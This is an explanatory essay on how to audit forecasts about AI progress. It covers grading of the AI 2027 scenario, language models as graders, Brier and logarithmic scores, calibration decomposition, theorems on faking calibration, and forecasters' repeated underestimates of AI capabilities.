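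The published summary was that progress had been "roughly 65%" as fast as predicted. The authors got this figure by grouping 15 predictions into categories and combining the category results, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the calculation. Treating the predictions separately would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Seven of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, and the authors did not want one subject to count for so much. They argued that most of their uncertainty was about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power, which is a good reason to give those seven predictions less weight. Still, the choice of weights changed the result by up to 26 percentage points, and making that choice when they published the scenario would have removed any suspicion that the results influenced it.

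Sometimes it was unclear even which prediction to grade. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, this length had grown 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path in the authors' April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. But it had grown only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Readers who had relied on the graph could fairly grade the prediction by the lower figure.

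The 65% leaves out predictions without numbers. The authors discussed those separately and judged most of them to be on pace. They called one passage, about how companies train their models, "an easy one" because it was already true when they published it. They also recorded a clear error. The scenario put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the gap among the top American companies was closer to zero to two months.

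The figure also does not reflect the authors' probabilities. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario described a single path, so they partly expected actual progress to be slower.

#### Objections from readers

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post questioned several of the verdicts on predictions without numbers:

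- The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", and the authors counted this in their favour. One reader had expected daily or weekly retraining and would have given a B or B minus. An author replied that continual learning comes only in early 2027 in the scenario.
- Another reader asked how claims about Agent-1, a fictional AI system, could be mostly correct. On the authors' own graph, Agent-1 seemed to need the ability to complete tasks lasting between a week and a month, which no known system could do.
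- A third objected to the evidence that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was "on track", which was that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safety classifications. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protection, which is a precaution and not a finding that the danger exists.

The last two objections are strong, because *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* accepted indirect evidence for claims that called for direct tests. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong added that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" the way they can grade a benchmark score.

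One of the low grades may have been too harsh. The authors marked AI's contribution to the speed of AI research as behind pace, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start of 2025. In the comments, they argued that it had grown substantially during the year, though it remained below the prediction.

#### Later grades

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a single figure. But the update also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and it did not grade the one about the largest Chinese company's computing power because there was too little data. Part of the change from 65% to 75% could therefore come from grading a different set of predictions. Calculating both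 figures on the same set would show how much.

Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by a particular survey. The survey showed no increase, although AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They were right to report the bad result, because a forecaster who can replace the measure after seeing the outcome will rarely be wrong.

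By November one of the weakest results had apparently reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by then. The comparison is uncertain because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the auditor should include that range in the grade.

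### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of forecasts by hand takes a lot of work, much of which language models can do. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that determined the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions. An expert forecaster checked a random 100 of them and found four errors: one wrong "yes", one wrong "no", and two questions that the system should have discarded instead of answering. The estimated error rate was 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

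At that rate, a pundit with 20 forecasts could expect about one wrong verdict. The rate would probably be higher for pundits, because their remarks are often vague and the researchers' questions were meant to have clear answers. The system recognised only one of the three questions that the expert would have thrown out as unanswerable, and spotting such questions matters much more when forecasts are badly worded.

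People make mistakes and disagree too, so a fair test compares a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this for 54 models, using 1,994 items that three people had each graded. The people's average kappa with one another was 0.80, and 27 of the models agreed with them about as well. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and six people judged whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found an average kappa of 0.76 between models and experts across ten studies.

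None of these three tests involved forecasts, and good agreement on one set of items doesn't guarantee it on another. The healthcare review describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered them. An auditor should therefore test a model on forecasts like those in the audit, including ones that are hard to judge.

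Models can also disagree with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) gave three models identical instructions for labelling medical advice, and the average kappa between them was 0.118, below the usual minimum of 0.60 for human judges. The choice of model can therefore affect a pundit's score, and an auditor who tries several models but publishes results from only one should say why.

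Running the same model twice does not reveal these errors. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a model could give almost the same verdicts each time and still be strongly biased by the order of the two answers it was comparing. Some models also rate longer answers higher regardless of quality. That could help a pundit who surrounds each forecast with a long explanation, so the model should be given only the forecast, its criteria and the evidence.

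A model may also grade something other than a prediction. *Hall of Fame*, the ranking that accompanies *HN Time Capsule*, is supposed to show which Hacker News users best predicted the following decade. One comment from 2015 received an A+ partly for being "clear-eyed" about the complexity of the programming language Go and for giving a good example about performance. Those points may have been excellent analysis, but they described Go as it was then and did not predict anything.

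For now, a sensible approach is to have two models from different companies find the evidence and propose verdicts without seeing the forecasters' names. People then decide every case where the models disagree or label the forecast unresolvable. They should also check a random sample of cases where the models agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

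## Scoring probabilities and checking calibration

The hit rate ignores how confident a forecaster was, so an auditor also needs to score the stated probabilities. The score should reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, but some scores that seem reasonable reward exaggeration instead.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. For one forecast it is (q − x)², where q is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

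Brier's version also added the squared gap for "it won't happen", which doubles every score. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) therefore calls the version given here the "Half-Brier Score". Anyone comparing published scores can tell which version was used by checking the score for a 50% forecast, which is 0.25 in the version given here and 0.5 in Brier's.

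The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 70% scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 30% chance. As with the Brier score, lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.69.

The two scores differ most in how they treat a confident error:

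| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so a forecaster who is wrong at 99% gets only a slightly larger penalty than one who is wrong at 95%. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so one failed forecast at 100% makes a forecaster's average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

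The Brier score is more practical for most pundits. They often say "certainly" without meaning 100%, and if an auditor scored the word that way, one wrong prediction would make their average logarithmic score infinitely bad. But the Brier score barely separates people who disagree about very unlikely events. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, which better reflects how much more surprised the second person should be.

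Here are both scores for the sample ledger:

| No. | Forecast | Stated probability | Came true? | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI shares fall 30% | 0.8 | No | 0.64 | 1.609 |
| 2 | AI shares rise | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| 3 | New flagship model | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 4 | Chatbots still make errors | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 5 | Bankruptcy | 0.6 | No | 0.36 | 0.916 |
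| 6 | Benchmark stall | 0.7 | No | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| 7 | Benchmark threshold | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 8 | National AI law | 0.6 | No | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 9 | Copyright settlement | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 10 | Robotaxis | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.357 |
| | **Total** | | | **2.37** | **6.59** |

Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.237 and a logarithmic score of 0.659. Someone with no opinion who said 50% every time would have got 0.25 and 0.693, slightly worse than the pundit. If the pundit had put the crash at 99% instead of 80%, the hit rate would still have been 60%, but the Brier score would have been 0.271 and the logarithmic score 0.959, both worse than saying 50% every time.

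### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a pundit believes that an event has probability p but announces q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it doesn't and the score is q². The Brier score that the pundit should expect is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

The derivative with respect to q is 2q − 2p, which is zero only when q = p. The second derivative, 2, is positive, so this is the minimum. The pundit therefore gets the best expected score by announcing the probability he or she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

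The same expression equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the pundit cannot avoid it. The first term is the penalty for announcing a probability other than the one the pundit believes, and it grows with the square of the difference between the two.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again holds only when q = p. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that both scores are *strictly* proper, meaning that any announcement other than p has a worse expected score.

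The hit rate fails this test. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects to be right 60% of the time whether they announce 60% or 99%, because both count as predicting that the event will happen. Announcing 99% sounds much more impressive and doesn't lower their expected hit rate. Under the Brier score, the exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.24 + 0.39² = 0.392, and under the logarithmic score, it raises the penalty from 0.67 to 1.85.

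The plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring, is easier to explain but is not a proper score. A person who believes an event is 60% likely and says so expects an average gap of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. By claiming to be certain it will happen, the same person can lower the expected gap to 0.40.

Proper scores discourage hedging as well as exaggeration. A pundit who believes 80% but says 50% will always score 0.25, while saying 80% would score 0.16 on average. But the honest forecast has a one-in-five chance of scoring 0.64, and hedging removes that risk. A pundit whose audience remembers only the worst failure may accept the worse average to avoid it, which is another reason to average scores over the whole record.

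Hedging by moving every probability halfway towards 50% would have improved the pundit's Brier score in the sample ledger from 0.237 to 0.229. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the score forecasters expect given their own beliefs. Forecasters whose beliefs are too confident can happen to score better by understating them. The proper remedy is to hold less confident beliefs, and the auditor has to check calibration to find out whether that is necessary.

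### Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

Forecasters can score badly because their probabilities are too high or too low, or because they can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, published a formula in 1973 that separates the two:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

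To use it, the auditor groups forecasts with the same stated probability and finds the share of each group that came true. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and that share, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, so it depends only on the outcomes. In the ledger, six of ten events happened, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

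| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share | Adds to calibration error | Adds to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.0640 | 0.0360 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.0020 | 0.0320 |
| **All** | **10** | **6** | **60%** | **0.0703** | **0.0733** |

For the 0.6 group, for example, the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. The group contains four of the ten forecasts, so it adds 0.01 × 4/10 = 0.004. The three parts give 0.0703 − 0.0733 + 0.24 = 0.237, the same score as before.

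The uncertainty term is also the score of someone who gave the overall share, 60%, as the probability of every event. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore uses it as a benchmark, and describes a useful forecast as one whose discrimination exceeds its calibration error. The sample pundit's discrimination exceeds calibration error by only 0.003. The logarithmic score divides in a similar way, using formulas in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019). For the ledger, calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0.191 − 0.205 + 0.673 = 0.659.

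However, nearly half of the pundit's discrimination comes from the failed crash forecast. Murphy's term counts how far each group's share lies from the average, in either direction. The 0.8 group's share was 0%, far from the 60% average, so the forecast counts as highly informative even though it pointed the wrong way. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case of a forecaster who says 0% for everything that happens and 100% for everything that doesn't. This forecaster gets the highest possible discrimination but also the highest possible calibration error, 1, so the total score is still terrible. An auditor who published only the discrimination figure would hide the fact that the forecaster was consistently wrong.

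A newer method, the CORP decomposition, avoids this. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits it to Dimitriadis and colleagues. The method merges neighbouring groups whenever forecasts in the group with the higher stated probability came true less often. It stops when the share that came true no longer falls as the stated probability rises. In the ledger, the 0.7 and 0.8 groups merge, and two of their four forecasts came true. This matches the 0.6 group's share, so all eight forecasts below 0.9 get a share of 50%, and the two at 0.9 get 100%.

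If the pundit had announced those shares, the Brier score would have been (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.20. The calibration error is how much this improves on the pundit's real score, 0.237 − 0.20 = 0.037. The discrimination is how much it improves on the benchmark, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. All of the discrimination comes from separating forecasts 3 and 4, the two easy calls, from the other eight. Among those eight, the pundit's choice between 60%, 70% and 80% carried no useful information.

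Two respectable methods give calibration errors of 0.070 and 0.037 for the same ten forecasts. Such a difference is not unusual. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* notes that, half a century after Murphy, researchers agree on what the parts of the Brier score mean but still dispute their exact form. The total score is the same whichever method is used, so any published audit should report it first.

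### Why ten forecasts are too few for a calibration chart

A calibration chart plots the stated probabilities along the bottom and the share of forecasts that came true up the side. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, where, for example, forecasts of 60% come true 60% of the time. Points below the diagonal mean the forecaster overestimated the chances of those events. A long flat stretch is a sign of weak discrimination.

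On a calibration chart of the sample ledger, the point for the 0.8 group would be at the bottom, far from the diagonal. That group contains a single forecast, so its share of hits could only have been 0% or 100%. The 0.6 group could not have landed on the diagonal either, because it contains four forecasts and no whole number of hits out of four makes 60%.

Luck alone produces some calibration error, and we can calculate how much to expect. If n forecasts at probability q are perfectly calibrated and independent, the squared gap between q and the share that comes true averages q(1 − q)/n. The calibration error formula multiplies each group's squared gap by n, so each group adds an average of q(1 − q) to the total, which is then divided by ten. For the ledger's four groups, the expected error from luck is (0.24 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 10 = 0.07.

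The pundit's calibration error was 0.0703. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who announced the same probabilities would expect almost exactly the same error, so the figure is not evidence of miscalibration. This comparison ignores the contradiction between forecasts 1 and 2, which no forecaster could be right to hold together.

With so few forecasts, comparing the averages is more useful than drawing a chart. The pundit's stated probabilities average 71%, and 60% of the events happened. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* calls this kind of overall bias "Calibration or Reliability-in-Large". The gap suggests overconfidence, but luck alone would typically move a calibrated forecaster's number of hits about 1.4 away from the expected 7.1, so six hits are not surprising.

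A useful chart needs far more data. For a group of forecasts at 70%, an auditor needs about 80 independent forecasts before the share that come true is likely to be within ten points of the true rate. Few pundits give 80 separate forecasts the same probability, but forecasting platforms can. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) reported on an analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas. So a forecaster or platform can be calibrated overall and still be biased on one subject.

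### How to look calibrated without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can be calibrated. If it rains every second day, a person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. Someone who noticed the pattern would alternate between 0% and 100% and get a Brier score of 0 instead of 0.25. The constant baseline Li and colleagues used for their Polymarket questions was calibrated in the same uninformative way.

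A less obvious trick is to hide overconfidence by adding easy forecasts. Suppose a pundit has made ten forecasts at 90% and only six came true. The pundit then adds thirty forecasts that are almost certain to come true, such as that a well-known chatbot will still exist next month, and gives each a 90% chance. Now 36 of 40 forecasts have come true, exactly 90%, so the point sits on the diagonal even though the original ten are as overconfident as before. This is one reason for the auditor to settle the list of forecasts first and to examine different kinds of question separately.

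Both tricks need some knowledge of how often things happen. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be sure of passing a calibration test in the long run. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true". The paper took seven years to go from technical report to publication.

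#### The game between the forecaster and the rainmaker

Hart presents the problem as a game. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, and an opponent, the rainmaker, decides whether it rains. Both know all the earlier forecasts and weather, but neither knows the other's choice for that day when making their own. Each probability the forecaster used is then compared with the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of days each probability was used. The forecaster wants this error to be small, and the rainmaker may try to make it large.

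If the forecaster follows a predictable rule, the rainmaker can work out each day's forecast, make it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. To avoid losing this way, the forecaster has to choose partly at random.

The proof has two steps. In the first, Hart supposes that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker throws. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each morning and round it to the nearest 10%, so that "70%" means a chance between 65% and 75%. Over many such days, the share with rain will almost certainly be between 60% and 80%. So for every strategy the rainmaker might use, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the calibration error to about ten points.

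The second step removes the need to know the weather's strategy. It uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which covers two-player games where each side has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If one player can find a reply to each of the opponent's strategies that achieves a certain result, then that player also has a single randomised strategy that achieves it against all of them. Hart points out that this kind of reasoning is usually a mistake, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. The theorem shows that it is valid in these games, so one randomised way of forecasting keeps the expected calibration error small whatever the weather does.

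Hart also shows how long this takes. The forecaster uses N evenly spaced probabilities, so rounding causes an error of at most 1/(2N). Luck adds at most ½√(N/T) on average after T days. When T = N³, both limits equal 1/(2N), so the expected error is at most 1/N. The forecaster therefore needs at most 1,000 days to bring the expected error down to ten percentage points or less, and at most 8,000 days to bring it down to five or less.

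No pundit has enough scorable forecasts for this, and pundits are unlikely to randomise their forecasts in the required way. The theorem matters more for automated systems, which can make thousands of forecasts. It also shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated over a long record without knowing the subject, contrary to a common assumption.

In a later result that Hart mentions, Foster and Hart showed that a procedure they call "calibeating" can use another person's forecasts to make new ones that are guaranteed to beat the original Brier score by the amount of that person's calibration error. Given a long enough record, an outsider can therefore correct miscalibration mechanically, but this correction cannot add discrimination that the forecasts lacked.

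### Whether a better test would catch the ignorant

Hart's two steps apply to many tests besides calibration, so switching to a stricter test may not help. Suppose a test nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Then each way the world might behave has a reply that passes, namely stating the true probabilities. The minimax theorem can turn these replies into one randomised strategy that passes whatever happens, and a forecaster needs to know only the test to use it.

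Alvaro Sandroni published a general result of this kind in 2003. Researchers later extended it to all tests that judge a single forecaster only by the forecasts they made along the way and the events that followed. Olszewski surveys this work in *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) and describes it as a literature on "strategic hypothesis testing".

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that is unlikely to reject an informed expert and that an ignorant one can't be confident of passing. The earlier results don't apply to it because it requires a complete theory from the expert, including the probabilities he or she would have given if events had gone differently. The test would be hard to use on pundits, because it is already hard to get them to give probabilities for what may actually happen. The paper also notes that an ignorant forecaster can pass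 any one of the ordinary tests, but nobody can pass all of them at once. An auditor who reports several measures therefore makes faking harder.

*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) showed that a tester who starts with a view about how the events arise can usually distinguish informed experts from uninformed ones. But the test rejects genuine experts on subjects where the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities anyway. That seems reasonable for pundits, because an audience has little need of an expert who tells it only what it could have worked out.

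The most practical way around this problem is to compare forecasters with one another. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The test works within a fixed time and needs neither a prior view nor forecasts about events that never arose. An ignorant forecaster can pass a test alone but can't do as well as an informed one, unless their probabilities happen to be close, in which case it matters little which of them people listen to.

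An auditor can make such a comparison with the logarithmic score. For each forecaster, the auditor multiplies together the probabilities given to the outcomes that occurred, then divides one product by the other. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. The sample pundit's total was 6.59, and saying 50% every time would have given 6.93. The difference is 0.34, so the pundit gave the actual outcomes a combined probability e^0.34, or 1.4, times as high as a coin-tosser would have. A reader who had thought the pundit equally likely to be an expert or a coin-tosser would raise the chance of "expert" only from 50% to 58%.

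Comparing two experts only partly solves the problem. The theorem assumes that one of them is informed, and if neither is, the comparison picks out the luckier one. Both must also have answered the same questions, which AI pundits seldom do. People who test AI systems as forecasters also favor comparison, but for more practical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that, because questions differ in difficulty, the only option is to compare forecasters with each other.

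### A 5% forecast that came true

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI "superforecasters" gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Superforecasters are people, and now programs, with outstanding records on forecasting questions. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years since.

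On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents showed the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another AI model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

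The Brier penalty is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and the logarithmic score is 3.00. If no AI had solved a problem by the end of the year, the Brier penalty would have been 0.0025. If 5% was the right probability, the expected Brier penalty was 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475, and the actual penalty was 19 times that.

A single miss of this size does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. Events that calibrated forecasters call 5% likely happen one time in twenty, and the forecasters score 0.9025 each time one does. Judging them by this forecast alone would also repeat the mistake of checking forecasts only after something dramatic happens. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), asked whether AI would solve one before July 2025. The 73 forecasters collectively said 1%. None had been solved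 by then, so they scored 0.0001, but they received little credit for it.

Several such misses would be another matter. Suppose somebody gives a 5% chance to each of ten unrelated advances:

| Advances that happen, out of ten | Probability if 5% was right each time |
|---|---|
| At least one | 40% |
| At least two | 9% |
| At least three | 1.2% |
| At least four | 0.1% |

One surprise in ten forecasts is ordinary, but three would be hard to explain by luck. The calculation requires all ten forecasts, because three surprises picked out of two hundred would be fewer than the ten a calibrated forecaster should expect.

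#### Two questions about the same prize

Whether the forecast missed depends on how the question is worded. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solved the Clay problem as written, but that some experts might see a loophole because the method relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. If the resolution criteria follow the written problem, the forecast clearly missed.

Another question on the subject takes much longer to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a 2% chance for 2027. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, and Clay's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.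 A proof from September 2026 therefore comes too late for 2027. Mayland will probably score 0.02² = 0.0004 for that deadline, even though AI found the proof more than a year before the deadline.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, while the panel's median for 2030 was about 20%. Someone who quoted only the 2% could make Mayland look unaware of progress in AI, but he reached that figure by reading the rules carefully. He said he found it satisfying to discover the two-year rule because an extreme probability would help his Brier score.

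#### Misses in the same direction

Alexander's larger complaint is that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well on other subjects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives figures for the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, and includes his own forecasts:

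| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
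| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. If all five figures are medians, each outcome had a 50% chance of being higher than its forecast. Five independent outcomes would all be higher only one time in 32.

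The five misses are not independent, though. Faster progress in AI raises test scores and revenue together, so they may amount to one large mistake about the speed of progress. Todd similarly says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, that many of his numbers fell halfway between the two possibilities, and that the faster trend continued. Counting years is safer than counting questions. If a calibrated group's errors all point the same way within each year but are independent from one year to the next, the chance of five straight years of underestimates is also 1 in 32.

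Todd also published the list in October, before the end of 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. For example, Todd forecast that the leading AI companies would reach a revenue rate of $225 billion by then, which might still turn out too high.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the survey's respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were already inclined to expect fast progress.

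The case that forecasters are miscalibrated is thus strong for forecasts of what AI can do, and weak for forecasts of its effects on the economy. A score averaged over many subjects can hide such a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It found the two groups about equally accurate overall, which doesn't show which group to trust about AI. An auditor should calculate calibration separately for AI capabilities, company finances, regulation and employment wherever there are enough forecasts, and should report the direction of the errors as well as their size. If events happen half the time, a forecaster who always gives them a 30% chance has the same average squared error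 as one who always gives them 70%, but a reader would need to raise the first forecaster's future probabilities and lower the second's.

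## Scoring a forecaster who contradicts himself or herself

A pundit who predicts both that an event will happen and that it won't is certain to get one hit and one miss. The hit is no evidence of foresight, because it was guaranteed. Contradictory pairs also pull a hit rate towards 50%, which raises the rate of any pundit whose other forecasts did worse than that. For example, a pundit with two hits in ten forecasts has a hit rate of 20%. Ten contradictory pairs would add ten hits and ten misses, raising the rate to 12 out of 30, or 40%.

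The Brier score is harder to improve this way. If the pundit gives probability p to the event and also to its opposite, one forecast misses by 1 − p and the other by p. The average squared error is

[(1 − p)² + p²] ÷ 2 = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

and it is the same whether or not the event happens. At 80% it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for admitting ignorance and saying 50%. At 100% it is 0.5. Giving both the event and its opposite a 20% chance also scores 0.34. That mistake is harder to notice, because someone who doubts everything rarely seems to be contradicting themselves.

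### What the contradiction cost the sample pundit

The pundit in the sample ledger gave an 80% chance that AI shares would end the year at least 30% lower and a 70% chance that they would end it higher. Both predictions would be wrong if shares fell by less than 30%, but they can't both be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 150%. Lowering each by 25 percentage points, to 55% and 45%, would bring the total to 100%.

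| What happens to AI shares | Total squared error at 0.8 and 0.7 | Total squared error at 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall at least 30% | 0.53 | 0.405 |
| Rise | 0.73 | 0.605 |
| Neither | 1.13 | 0.505 |

The lower probabilities score better in every row. The pundit could have worked this out in January without knowing anything about AI or the stock market. Shares rose, so the contradiction added 0.125 to the pundit's penalty, and correcting it would have improved the whole ledger's Brier score from 0.237 to 0.2245.

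The auditor should keep both forecasts in the score, mark them as a contradictory pair, and report the hit together with the miss. Throwing both out would reward the pundit, because the other eight forecasts have a better Brier score of 0.205. No extra penalty is needed, because the Brier score already includes one.

### Coherence and Dutch books

Probabilities are coherent if they do not contradict one another, meaning that a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes could produce them. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that the ledger's result holds under any continuous proper scoring rule. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome, and no coherent set can be beaten in this way. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti began this line of work in 1974 using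 squared errors.

A diagram helps explain the result. The horizontal axis is the probability of a crash, and the vertical axis is the probability of a rise. The three outcomes are the points (1, 0) for a crash, (0, 1) for a rise and (0, 0) for neither. Every coherent pair of probabilities is a weighted average of these points, so it lies in the triangle between them. The pundit's pair, (0.8, 0.7), lies outside. The nearest point in the triangle is (0.55, 0.45), and moving the forecast there brings it closer to all three corners. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome, so the move reduces the error whichever outcome occurs.

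Contradictions can be less obvious than this one. If one event always includes another, the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. A pundit therefore contradicts himself or herself by giving a 95% chance to a fall of at least 30% in AI shares but only 55% to any fall at all. Predd and colleagues compare these probabilities with a coherent pair, 60% for the narrower event and 90% for the broader one. The coherent pair has the lower total penalty whatever happens: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only the broader one does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

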